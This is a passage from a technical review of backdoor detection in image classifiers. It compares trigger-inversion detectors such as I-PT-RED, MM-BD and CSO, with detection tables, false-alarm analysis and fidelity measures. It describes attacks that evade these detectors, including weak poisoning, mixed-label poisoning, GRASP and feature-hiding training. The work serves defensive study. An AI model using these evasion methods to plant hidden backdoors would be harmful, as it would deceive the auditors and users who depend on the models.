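BTI-DBF uses a mask to divide the network's internal features, so that those inside the mask should give the right class and those outside it should give a wrong one. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the features inside the mask stay the same and those outside it change as much as possible. The suspected target is the class that the network most often assigns to the altered images.

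Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, identified a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so it can fill up with ones. The masked features are then all the features, which give the right class, and the second term no longer depends on the image because every feature in it is zero. The generator then has no features outside the mask to work on. Xu and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty on the size of the mask. They found that BTI-DBF could miss ordinary patch backdoors, whose features differ less from normal ones than those of more elaborate triggers.

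The BAN method combines the repaired mask with a disturbance of the network itself. It multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, choosing small values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. These errors should be spread over many classes in a clean network, but they tend to collect in the target class if the network has a backdoor, because the disturbance activates the neurons that carry it. Results from the disturbance alone varied greatly between random starts, so BAN also removes the features that the network needs for correct answers. If the remaining predictions concentrate on one class, the auditor reports a backdoor.

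BAN's detection step was 1.37 times as fast as BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on a 200-class version of ImageNet. It does not produce a trigger, so an auditor who wants to know what the attacker added must use another method.

Detection rates for these methods depend heavily on how much data the attacker poisoned. When Yang and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate for a patch attack from 5% to 0.1%, UNICORN's detection rate was 54%, compared with the 95% its developers had reported, and BTI-DBF's was 72%, compared with a reported 100%.

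## Where additive search misses backdoors or raises false alarms

Those low rates for UNICORN and BTI-DBF come from a December 2025 re-test in which I-PT-RED also did much worse than in its original experiment. Yang and colleagues, whose work appeared at ICML in 2026, ran five existing detectors on the same networks to measure their own improvement, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). Two of the three researchers, Miller and Kesidis, had helped invent both I-PT-RED and MM-BD. They had no obvious reason to run their own older methods badly, although a weak baseline does make an improvement look larger.

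The researchers trained ten backdoored networks with randomly chosen target classes for each type of attack, and ten clean networks for each dataset. They ran every detector on every network five times with different random seeds, giving 50 trials per setting. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the right target class. To make the problem hard, they poisoned roughly the fewest images that would still give an attack success rate of about 90%.

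The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10 when all nine other classes were sources. The input-aware trigger differs for every image, the label-consistent attack poisons only images already in the target class, and the quantization trigger (Bpp) reduces the number of colour levels.

| Trigger and poisoning rate | I-PT-RED | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
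| Chessboard, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 |
| One pixel, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 38 | 100 |
| Blended patch, 5% | 90 | 82 | 98 | 76 | 100 |
| Warp (WaNet), 5% | 46 | 26 | 90 | 56 | 34 |
| Label-consistent, 5% | 10 | 0 | 30 | 74 | 4 |
| Quantization, 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 6 |
| Input-aware, 5% | 4 | 44 | 76 | 34 | 32 |
| Patch, 0.1% | 0 | 90 | 82 | 54 | 72 |
| None (clean networks) | 62 | 72 | 86 | 52 | 0 |

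I-PT-RED found every chessboard and single-pixel trigger and most of the blended patches, but few of the other triggers. Some of its lowest scores may come from false alarms. It raised an alarm in 38% of trials on clean networks, and if such alarms fall on a random class, one in ten will fall on the right target by chance. That alone would give a score of about 4%, which is what it scored on the input-aware trigger.

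The published version of BTI-DBF always reports a backdoor. Yang and colleagues added a threshold, but at the lenient setting in the table, the method still flagged every clean network. A stricter setting passed 40% of the clean networks but found only 12% of the patches.

A false-alarm rate of 38% would make I-PT-RED's results hard to use, even for triggers it always detects. If five in 100 networks contained a chessboard backdoor, the method would flag all five, along with about 36 of the 95 clean networks, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

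### Attacks with one source class

The pairwise search has a clear advantage when the attacker uses a single source class. These are the results for one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, again in percent:

| Trigger and poisoning rate | I-PT-RED | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, 0.2% | 100 | 70 | 32 | 28 | 86 |
| One pixel, 3% | 100 | 78 | 68 | 80 | 100 |
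| Blended patch, 2% | 90 | 60 | 52 | 28 | 74 |
| Input-aware, 3% | 40 | 28 | 10 | 28 | 60 |
| Warp, 5% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| Patch, 0.1% | 10 | 94 | 66 | 80 | 84 |
| Quantization, 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 46 |

Against one-to-one attacks, I-PT-RED did as well on the first three triggers as it had with nine source classes, while Neural Cleanse and MM-BD did worse. Because Neural Cleanse pools all nine other classes, it relies on collateral damage to detect these attacks. Yang and colleagues reduced that damage with the correctly labelled poisoned images described earlier. For the single-pixel trigger, average collateral damage fell from 36% to 4%. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 78% to 10%, while I-PT-RED's fell from 100% to 84%.

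### Triggers that do not fit the additive model

The all-to-one patch backdoors that I-PT-RED missed were strong. Fifty poisoned images were enough to make the patch work on 99.9% of test images, and the Neural Cleanse and MM-BD scores show that the backdoor left a detectable trace in the weights.

The blended trigger helps to explain the failure, because it is the same kind of 3-by-3 random patch at 20% opacity. Its change also depends on the picture underneath, but is only a fifth as large. If the opaque patch has an L2 norm of about 2.1, as estimated earlier, the blended one has a norm of about 0.42. The chessboard in this test had a norm of about 0.46 and the single pixel about 0.51. I-PT-RED did well on these three triggers with small norms and badly on the one with a large norm, which suggests that the norm matters more than whether the change depends on the picture.

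The comparison is imperfect because the blended attack used 50 times as many poisoned images. The result also conflicts with an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, who found I-PT-RED generally ineffective against both blended and opaque patches. Ordinary class features also seem to matter, because I-PT-RED found 54% of the opaque patches when the CSO penalty steered its search away from those features.

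Additive search can sometimes find triggers that aren't additive. On GTSRB, a 43-class set of German traffic signs, I-PT-RED found 80% of the warping triggers and 92% of the quantization triggers. On a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, it found 28% of the warping triggers and none of the quantization triggers. An auditor therefore can't tell from the trigger's mechanism alone whether the search will work.

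This kind of failure can't be detected from the search's output. As with a clean network, the search finds a vector for every pair of classes, the backdoored pair's vector is about as large as the rest, and the p-value is high. A high p-value is therefore evidence against a faint additive trigger, but much weaker evidence against any other kind.

### MM-BD and the effect of weak poisoning

MM-BD avoids the mismatch because it does not model a trigger. For each class $c$, it looks for the image that the network assigns to $c$ by the widest margin:

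$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. The image's pixels can take any values in the permitted range, and the result usually has no recognizable content. The program starts from random pixels, applies gradient ascent, and clips the values back into range. Wang and colleagues repeat this from 30 starting points and keep the largest margin. The method needs no clean images and only one set of searches per class.

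A backdoor should inflate the target's margin in two ways, because overfitting to the trigger raises the target's score and also suppresses the scores of the other classes. The auditor applies the order-statistic test to the largest margin $r_{\max}$, with a Gamma distribution $G$ fitted to the other $K-1$ margins:

$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

With ten classes, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if the chance of an ordinary class having so large a margin is less than about 1 in 175. The auditor has to estimate that chance from nine values, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

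The margin depends on how often the trigger appears in training, so an attacker can shrink it by poisoning fewer images. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sorts points in a plane into three classes. They trained it on 500 points per class and added either 10 or 100 poisoned ones. Both versions had about 91% accuracy on clean points, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. The target class's margin was abnormally large in both, but much more obviously so with 100.

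Yang and colleagues observed the same effect on CIFAR-10. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased MM-BD's detection rate from 30% to 78% for the label-consistent attack, from 0% to 66% for quantization, from 76% to 88% for the input-aware trigger, and from 90% to 98% for the warp. Much of the gap between the re-test and the developers' own results is therefore due to the poisoning rate.

Weak poisoning had little effect on I-PT-RED's detection of additive triggers. The one-to-one chessboard attack used 100 poisoned images, a tenth as many as in the original experiment, and the method still detected it every time. In principle, a weakly learned trigger should need a larger perturbation, as in the earlier example with three features, which would make the target look like the easiest of the ordinary classes instead of an outlier. The higher-rate test included only MM-BD and its CSO variant,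 so we can't tell from it whether more poisoning would have helped I-PT-RED detect patches or warps.

The number of source classes also affects MM-BD, although Wang and colleagues designed it to work with any number. Its detection rate for the single-pixel attack was 100% with nine source classes but 68% with one, even though the one-class version had six times the poisoning rate.

### Visible triggers

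Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, give two reasons why a search for small-norm perturbations cannot find visible objects such as a pair of glasses. An object that covers part of the picture has a large norm, so even a perfect reconstruction of it would not stand out from the perturbations found for class pairs that have no backdoor. The auditor would also have to work out where the object goes, and a search that adjusts a mask and a pattern together can easily end up with something unrelated to the trigger.

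Their solution reverses the measurement. I-PT-RED fixes the share of images that must change class and measures how large the perturbation has to be. The new method fixes the size and measures the largest share of images that it can move, which they call the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. For each pair of classes:

1. Choose a square of width $w$ and put it in the same place on every clean image from the source class.
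2. Adjust the pixels inside the square by gradient steps to raise the average probability of the target class.
3. Record $\rho_{stw}$, the share of images that now go to the target.
4. Repeat for several widths and average the shares.

The auditor reports a backdoor if the highest average among all pairs exceeds a threshold. The squares range from 8% to 22% of the image's width, or 3 to 7 pixels for CIFAR-10. A larger square could hold a recognisable object from the target class, which would make even a clean network assign images to that class.

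The method relies on two properties of visible triggers. If the attacker varies the object's position in the training images, the network learns to respond to it anywhere, so the auditor's square can go in any corner. Part of the object is often enough to get this response, so the square can be smaller than the trigger. But when the researchers cropped the triggers to 36% of their original size, the attacks' success rates ranged from 21% for bullet holes on house numbers to 73% for an insect on pictures of cats.

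Xiang and colleagues tested nine attacks on five datasets, with triggers that included a rainbow behind aeroplanes, a tennis ball beside a chihuahua and sunglasses on Barack Obama. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would have separated all nine backdoored networks from their clean counterparts, and the pair with the highest average was always the true one. Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine, even though the researchers had tuned its penalty weight in its favour. But they tested only one backdoored network per attack and derived the range of good thresholds from these same results.

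They suggest that this detector and I-PT-RED together cover every trigger that could escape a human inspector. Probably neither covers the patches in the 2025 re-test. They were too large for I-PT-RED, and each attack always put its patch in the same place, so nothing in training taught the network to recognise it elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues trained a network with a butterfly always in the bottom left corner. The butterfly worked on 99.7% of test images when placed in that corner, on 14.4% when moved one column to the right, and on 4.1% at random positions. A square in the wrong corner would probably miss such a trigger. Xiang and colleagues would reply that a noisy patch in a fixed place is easy to spot in the training data, but an auditor who receives only the finished network doesn't know whether anyone checked that data.

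### Classes that are easy to reach

The intrinsic backdoors mentioned earlier can arise when a class has such strong, simple features that adding a small amount of them to many images moves those images into the class. This causes a false alarm in a clean network. It can also cause the search to miss the backdoor in a backdoored network, because the class with these features lengthens the tail of the null distribution and the true target class no longer stands out.

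The TrojAI programme found that such natural triggers are common. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a network that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. According to the report, natural triggers caused substantial false positives, particularly in networks without adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small perturbations.

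One of the programme's teams developed a check called Ex-Ray for alarms of this kind. It first looks for the smallest set of internal neurons whose activations, when exchanged between images of two classes, also exchange the predicted labels. If two people differ only in their noses, for example, these would be the neurons that respond to noses. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons through which the recovered trigger acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is made of ordinary class features and Ex-Ray dismisses the alarm. The check improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25%. It needs only a trigger and clean images of both classes, so it could also follow an additive search. However, if an attacker built a trigger from the target class's own features, Ex-Ray might dismiss the alarm.

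### Why the re-test had so many false alarms

I-PT-RED raised no alarms on the 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks in the original experiment, but it raised 19 in 50 trials on ten clean networks in the re-test. Each network could account for at most five alarms, so the alarms came from at least four networks. The difference between the experiments is unlikely to be due to chance. A threshold of 0.05 should give false alarms in about 5% of cases, so the fitted Gamma distribution must have had too short a tail for the ten networks.

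Several differences in set-up could be responsible:

- **The network.** The original experiment used ResNet-20, and the re-test used ResNet-18, which is far larger despite its name. Training also differed, with 100 passes over the data instead of 200. Average accuracy on clean images was almost the same (91.6% and 91.5%), so the newer networks were not simply worse, but their classes may be less equally difficult to reach.
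- **The search.** Yang and colleagues describe the search with cross-entropy loss instead of the mean probability, and they say that all the detectors they ran start from random values, not from zero. The starting point evidently affected some verdicts, because 19 is not a multiple of five, which means that at least one network passed in some runs and failed in others.
- **The range of networks.** The inventors developed I-PT-RED on networks from a single training recipe, whose reciprocals happened to have a lighter tail than the Gamma distribution predicts.

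The re-test changed all of these at once, so it cannot show which matters most. The number of clean images does not explain the difference on CIFAR-10, where both experiments used 100 per class. It might on GTSRB, where the auditor had only ten per class and I-PT-RED passed just 42% of the clean networks. In their work on visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues found that with ten or fewer images, a small pattern can make even a clean network misclassify most of them. But I-PT-RED also had ten images per class on TinyImageNet and passed every clean network there.

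The classes may explain this contrast. Many traffic signs differ only in a digit or a small symbol, so a small perturbation should turn one into another. Yet the clean networks classified 95% of signs correctly, so the correction for class confusion does not help with such pairs. On TinyImageNet, accuracy was only 66%, so confusion may have been spread over so many pairs that none stood out. CSO's penalty raised I-PT-RED's pass rate to 66% on GTSRB and 72% on CIFAR-10, which gives some support to the idea that class features are partly responsible.

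The other detectors also raised false alarms. MM-BD passed 76% of the clean networks on GTSRB and 78% on TinyImageNet, although its threshold should also give only 5% false alarms. Wang and colleagues warn that a severely imbalanced training set can inflate a class's margin much as a backdoor does. Neural Cleanse passed 62% of the clean networks on GTSRB and only 10% on TinyImageNet. Even if the mask sizes were normally distributed, its fixed limit of two deviations should raise alarms on about 60% of clean networks with 40 classes.

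### Trigger inversion in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI results look much better than those of the re-test. Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the programme's rounds, and they call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. The target for the first round was a cross-entropy loss below 0.3465 (TrojAI, 2020, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*). This is half of 0.693, the loss of a detector that gives every network a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

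The final report lists results for 17 rounds, and in 15 of them the best entry had a loss below that first target. The two exceptions were a September 2022 image classification round, with a loss of 0.48, and a network traffic round, with 0.65. Scores also varied between teams. In the December 2020 image classification round, the best team had a loss of 0.32 and another had 1.54, much worse than guessing.

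These figures are weak evidence about additive search in particular. The image methods mostly looked for patches, and the teams could learn from labelled sample networks, which the auditor lacks. One team's detector for image triggers gained about ten percentage points of accuracy with every tenfold increase in sample networks. Some of the listed successes did not involve recovering a trigger. For the game-playing agents, the team with near-perfect scores trained a classifier on how sensitive each agent's decisions were to its inputs, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this is not explicit trigger inversion.

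They also list limits common to all trigger inversion methods. These methods assume that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space. They take a lot of computation and careful tuning, and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. An attacker can also make the search harder. Gradient-based searches are helped by the fact that a backdoored network often responds to approximate versions of the trigger, which gives them a wide area to find. A team at Indiana University showed with an attack called GRASP that training can narrow this area, so that these searches miss the trigger while the attacker's exact version still works.

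## Keeping ordinary class features out of the search

A search for the smallest perturbation picks up the target class's ordinary features along with any trigger, which can hide a backdoor or make a clean network look suspicious. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet network that labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when a 25-by-25-pixel patch covered one corner. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. A clean TrojAI network had two traffic-sign classes that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. A scanner recovered a pattern resembling that symbol and reported a backdoor.

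Natural triggers are common. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 normally trained models from trusted sources and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard VGG-16 network assign 94% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class. They attribute these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data.

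The Ex-Ray check described earlier looks for natural triggers after the search. It removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but missed detections rose by up to 30%. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), from Yang and colleagues, instead steers the search itself away from the features of the suspected target class.

### The argument for a linear classifier

Consider a detector that gives each class $k$ the highest score that any input $y$ of length 1 can reach. With weight vector $w_k$, this is

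$$l_k=\max_{\lVert y\rVert=1} w_k\cdot y=\lVert w_k\rVert .$$

A clean class with strong features may have a longer weight vector than the backdoor's target, so the target need not stand out.

Yang and colleagues require $y$ to be orthogonal to every clean training example of class $k$. They treat a clean class's weight vector $w_k$ as a weighted sum of that class's examples, so every term of $w_k\cdot y$ is zero and $l_k=0$, however strong the class's features are.

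The target's weight vector also contains a poisoned example $b$ with some positive weight $\alpha$. This example is a source image with the trigger added, so one generally cannot build it by adding up multiples of clean target images. If $b_\perp$ is the part of $\alpha b$ at right angles to all those images, then

$$l_t=\max_{\lVert y\rVert=1} b_\perp\cdot y=\lVert b_\perp\rVert>0 .$$

Only the backdoored class keeps a positive score.

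The same restriction changes the earlier example with three features, where the weight difference between target and source was $(3,4,0)$ in the clean network and $(3,4,12)$ in the backdoored one. A perturbation had to shift the score by more than 5, and the trigger lay along the third feature. Suppose the target's ordinary features lie along $(3,4,0)$. In the clean network, no perturbation at right angles to that direction shifts the score. In the backdoored network, such a perturbation can shift the score only through the third feature, and the smallest one that shifts it by 5 is $(0,0,5/12)$.

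The last row of the table shows what happens if the auditor misjudges the direction of the ordinary features and uses $(4,3,0)$.

| Search | Norm, clean network | Norm, backdoored network | Cosine with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.0 | 0.385 | 0.92 |
| At right angles to (3, 4, 0) | none works | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 | 1 |
| At right angles to (4, 3, 0) | 3.57 | 0.414 | 0.99 |

The restriction raises the norm for the backdoored network by only 8%. Even with the wrong direction, the ratio between the two networks grows from 2.6 to 8.6. The benefit is greatest for a weakly learned trigger. When the third weight was only 5, the unrestricted search gave norms of 1.0 and 0.71, which are too close to identify the backdoored network confidently. With $(3,4,0)$ excluded, the smallest solution for the backdoored network has norm 1.0 and lies exactly along the trigger, while the clean network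 again has no solution.

Real classifiers are more complicated, even linear ones. A standard multi-class perceptron also subtracts an image from the weights of any class it mistakes the image for, so an input that opposes the images subtracted from a clean class's weights can keep that class's score above zero. Strict orthogonality can also exclude too much. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and only 3,072 values per image, so the images of one class probably span the whole pixel space and leave no direction to search. In any case, the auditor has only a few clean images, not the training set.

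### Learning the masks and adding the penalty

The practical method therefore works with internal features and replaces the strict condition with a penalty. Let $h(x)$ be the features of image $x$ at a chosen layer and $B$ the rest of the network. For each class $t$, the auditor learns a soft mask $m_t$, with values between 0 and 1, that marks the features the network uses to recognise the class. It minimises

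$$\sum_{x\in D_t}\Big[\ell\big(B(m_t\odot h(x)),\,t\big)-\ell\big(B((1-m_t)\odot h(x)),\,t\big)\Big],$$

where $D_t$ is the set of clean images from class $t$ and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The masked features should be enough to recognise the class, and the remaining features should not be.

BTI-DBF uses a similar objective but learns one mask for all classes. With a shared mask, CSO's detection rate fell from 96% to 88% on single-source patch attacks and from 70% to 36% on mixed-label attacks, in which the attacker also adds correctly labelled triggered images from other classes. These figures, and those below on layers, penalty weights and clean images, are for CSO combined with MM-BD, the detector based on the largest margin.

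For a candidate image $z$ with a trial trigger, the penalty is the average rectified cosine similarity between its features and the masked features of the class:

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\left(0,\;\frac{h(z)\cdot (m_t\odot h(x))}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert m_t\odot h(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The penalty is zero when the two feature vectors are at right angles or point in opposite directions. Without the rectification, the optimiser could lower the loss by moving away from the class's features instead of finding the trigger. Removing it reduced detection of the single-source patches from 96% to 70%.

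In I-PT-RED, the search for source $s$ and target $t$ now minimises

$$\sum_{x\in D_s}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+v),\,t\big)+\lambda\,C_t(x+v)\Big].$$

The auditor still compares the norms of the finished vectors. Ordinary pairs can still reach the target in this version, because the penalty only discourages using class features, but they should need larger vectors.

Yang and colleagues compute the penalty at the last convolutional layer. When they moved it there from the ninth layer, detection of the patches rose from 74% to 96%, and the share of clean networks that passed rose from 88% to 96%. CSO needs a layer where triggers and class features point in different directions, and this difference grows with depth. For a patch trigger, clean images of the target class were more similar to one another than to triggered images by 0.08 at the fifth layer and by 0.24 at the last. CEPA, by contrast, worked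 better in an early layer.

The weight $\lambda$ should make the penalty roughly as important as the detector's own objective. That weight is 0.1 for I-PT-RED, 0.01 for Neural Cleanse and 400 for MM-BD, whose margins are much larger. An auditor can apply this rule without tuning on backdoored networks. MM-BD's results changed little between 400 and 800, but a weight of 100 reduced detection of the patches to 70%. Yang and colleagues did not vary $\lambda$ for I-PT-RED. At 0.1, the penalty cannot exceed 0.1 per image, whereas the cross-entropy of an image with a target probability of one half is 0.69, so the penalty may have little influence for much of the search.

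Ten clean images per class are enough for the masks, and five gave almost the same results. With one image per class, 30% of the trials on clean networks produced false alarms. The detection rate for patches was still 90% when 30% of the images had wrong labels, and blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference.

### Gains for I-PT-RED

On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped I-PT-RED most against the patch with nine source classes, raising detection from 0% to 54%. Detection rose from 46% to 62% for warping triggers and from 90% to 100% for blended patches. The share of clean networks that passed rose from 62% to 72%.

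The gain for patches is unlikely to be chance. Trials on the same network are not independent, but the gain is 27 trials out of 50, which must involve at least six of the ten networks. The gain for clean networks is only five trials and could be chance. False alarms remain frequent, at 28% instead of the intended 5%.

CSO made no difference to the label-consistent and quantization triggers, which I-PT-RED still found in only 10% of trials. It raised detection of the input-aware trigger only from 4% to 12%. These triggers change each picture differently or barely resemble a shared vector, and removing class features from the search doesn't change that. Detection of the patch with one source class also rose only from 10% to 12%. The penalty did help when the patch had nine source classes, possibly because nine pairs then lead to the target and any of them can stand out.

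### MM-BD with the same penalty

With CSO, MM-BD's search for the largest margin of class $t$ minimises

$$-\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\neq t}g_k(z)\Big]+\lambda\,C_t(z),$$

where the part in square brackets is the margin. The original method had no use for clean images, and a wish to exploit them led Yang and colleagues to CSO. The combination was the strongest detector overall in their tests. The table compares it with I-PT-RED plus CSO on CIFAR-10, in percent of correct verdicts.

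| Trigger | I-PT-RED + CSO, nine sources | MM-BD + CSO, nine sources | I-PT-RED + CSO, one source | MM-BD + CSO, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| One pixel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended patch | 100 | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| Patch | 54 | 92 | 12 | 96 |
| Warp | 62 | 88 | 10 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 12 | 84 | 60 | 48 |
| Label-consistent | 10 | 76 | not tested | not tested |
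| Quantization | 10 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| None (clean networks) | 72 | 96 | 72 | 96 |

MM-BD gains more from the penalty than I-PT-RED does. Its detection rate rose from 30% to 76% for the label-consistent attack and from 32% to 78% for the single-source chessboard. In the earlier example of 100 networks with five chessboard backdoors, MM-BD with CSO would wrongly flag about four clean networks, compared with about 27 for I-PT-RED with CSO. MM-BD's false-alarm rate was higher on the other two datasets, at 14% on traffic signs and 12% on TinyImageNet.

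The additive search is better than MM-BD at finding faint additive triggers with few source classes, and it returns a perturbation for the auditor to examine. On both the traffic signs and TinyImageNet, I-PT-RED with CSO detected at least 90% of the all-to-one attacks that used the chessboard trigger, compared with 48% for MM-BD with CSO. An auditor could reasonably run both methods and correct the thresholds for the extra test.

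Yang and colleagues also tested the statistic used in the linear argument, the largest score, in place of the largest margin. It passed as many clean networks but detected fewer attacks, including only 46% of the mixed-label single-pixel attacks, compared with 94% for the margin. The linear argument therefore motivates the penalty but does not explain why the margin works better.

### Can triggers and class features be separated?

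CSO works only if the network represents the trigger differently from the target class's ordinary features. Yang and colleagues tested this with the same rectified cosine similarity, measured at the last convolutional layer. For six of eight triggers, the similarity between triggered images and clean target images was 0.21 to 0.33, well below the 0.50 to 0.77 among the clean target images themselves. Source images without a trigger were already about 0.3 similar to the target class, so these triggers added little or no similarity.

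The input-aware and quantization triggers were exceptions, raising the similarity from about 0.25 to around 0.6, so the penalty probably suppresses part of these triggers along with the class features. Among the attacks with nine source classes, the quantization trigger was also the hardest for MM-BD with CSO to detect.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues offer indirect support in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They measured the angle between the gradients of a network's weights on clean images and on triggered images. For most attacks the angle was large, which suggests that the network learns the backdoor largely separately from its main task. The angle was much smaller for attacks with one source class, and smaller still for a composite attack whose trigger combines ordinary features. Defences generally did worse where the angle was small. However, separate gradients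 do not guarantee separate features, since the input-aware trigger had a large angle in this study but a high feature similarity in the other.

Yang and colleagues then designed an attack against their own method, using a trigger made from the target class's features. With "dog" as the target class, the attacker blended random 8-by-8 crops of a dog's face into the training images. As the blend became stronger, the similarity between triggered images and real dogs rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 among real dogs. MM-BD with CSO still detected 90% of the attacks with the strongest blend and at least 96% of the others. *CSO-LLM*, which adapts the method to language models, calls this success "somewhat surprising".

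One possible explanation comes from the linear argument. A poisoned example contains a source image as well as the trigger, and the source image has features that dogs lack. Even if the trigger consists entirely of dog features, $b_\perp$ still contains the source image's non-dog features, so the target class still has a positive score. If this also happens in deep networks, the search can identify the right class without recovering the trigger.

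Other attacks reduced detection more. In one, the attacker trains the network to give clean and triggered images indistinguishable internal features, which requires control over training. MM-BD with CSO detected 40% of these backdoors, and MM-BD alone detected none. A mixed-label attack needs only access to the training data. As the share of correctly labelled triggered images rose from zero to 0.3% of the training set, detection of patch backdoors fell from 96% to 46%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 92% to 89%. In a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, MM-BD with CSO found 78% of ordinary patch backdoors but only 20% of mixed-label ones. Yang and colleagues ran all these stress tests with MM-BD, so the tests do not show how well I-PT-RED with CSO would perform.

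A more basic objection comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which argues that triggers can't be distinguished from features already in the data without strong assumptions about the data. An attacker can use a plausible but rare feature as a trigger, and some features work as triggers without any poisoning. For example, adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes networks more likely to label them as deer. CSO in effect assumes that a class's ordinary features are those visible in the auditor's clean images. If a feature occurs in 5% of a class's images, a random set of ten has a 60% chance of not including it. The mask may then leave the feature out, and the search can mistake a rare but natural feature for a trigger.

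## How closely a recovered pattern matches the real trigger

A search that finds a planted backdoor rather than a natural feature may still return a pattern that differs from the attacker's trigger. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter call a recovered pattern successful if it makes the network misclassify images as the attacker intended, and faithful if it resembles the real trigger. Many recovered patterns are successful but not faithful.

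### Measures of success and resemblance

An auditor measures success by adding the pattern to clean images that the search did not use and counting how many the network assigns to the target class. Success on the search's own images is high by construction, because the search runs until most of them have changed class.

Resemblance is harder to measure, and measuring it requires knowing the real trigger. Researchers often compare locations using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both patterns change divided by the number that at least one of them changes. Small errors lower the IoU sharply. If a recovered 3-by-3 patch is shifted one column from the real one, the two share six of twelve pixels and the IoU is only 0.5. An additive search usually changes every pixel a little, so the IoU also depends on how large a change must be to count.

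*DeBackdoor* (2025) compares the shapes of the recovered and real triggers using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors but ignores their lengths. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images, and equals 1 if the images are identical. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) uses the average pixel difference between the two triggers, which is sensitive to size as well as shape. It separately scores whether the recovered trigger still works.

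A recovered pattern can have perfect cosine similarity to the real trigger but still be far from it in L2 distance. Suppose the real trigger is a chessboard pattern with an L2 norm of 1.2, and the search returns the same pattern with a norm of 0.1. Their cosine similarity is 1, but the distance between them is 1.1, only slightly less than the 1.2 for an all-zero pattern.

For triggers that are physical objects, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) checks whether the recovered trigger is the right kind of object, such as sunglasses or a hat, and whether it has the right colour. In one example, recovered triggers with slightly wrong colours still fooled the network 99.68% of the time.

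### What the pixel search returns

In the test described earlier, Xiang and colleagues used a chessboard trigger of norm 1.2, and the search returned a chessboard for all 25 networks. The recovered patterns had an average norm of 0.101, about one-twelfth of the trigger's, with a standard deviation of 0.017.

The stopping rule explains why the recovered pattern is so faint. Let $\rho(a)$ be the share of source images that change class when the auditor adds $a v^*$, the real trigger scaled by a factor $a$. This share is almost zero at $a=0$ and close to 1 at $a=1$, the strength the attacker used. A search that increases $a$ from zero stops at the first value for which $\rho(a)\ge0.8$, which was about $a=0.08$ in these networks. The recovered norm therefore reflects how small a perturbation is enough to reach that threshold, and is almost no guide to how much the attacker added.

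Planting a backdoor also takes a stronger pattern than activating it. Xiang and colleagues chose a norm of 0.2 as the smallest that reliably planted the chessboard pattern, but a norm of 0.1 was enough to activate the backdoor in the networks trained with a norm of 1.2.

A pattern this faint may work only inside the auditor's software. If a norm of 0.101 is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 0.0018, or 0.46 of a brightness level. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file rounds every value to a whole level, which would erase the pattern. Xiang and colleagues allowed pixel values to be any real number, so their experiments do not cover the effect of rounding.

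One pattern recovered from a network with the fainter chessboard, of norm 0.2, is clearly a chessboard, but it lowers nearly half of the pixels, whereas the real trigger only raises pixels. The network probably responds more to the contrast between neighbouring pixels than to overall brightness. Raising every second pixel by $a$ is the same as raising all pixels by $a/2$ and then alternately adding and subtracting $a/2$. If only the alternating part matters, the search can omit the uniform part, which reduces the norm by 29%. The result still looks like a chessboard, but its cosine similarity with the real trigger is only 0.71.

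The search recovered less of the four-pixel trigger. In Xiang and colleagues' example, it changed a region around one of the four pixels, near the top left, and did not restore the other three. The poisoned images always contained all four changes, so nothing in training discouraged the network from responding to one of them alone. If the recovered region were 3 by 3 pixels, its IoU with the real trigger would be 1/12, or about 0.08, even though the pattern causes the network to classify at least 80% of the auditor's source images as the target class.

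### From CEPA's feature shift back to an image

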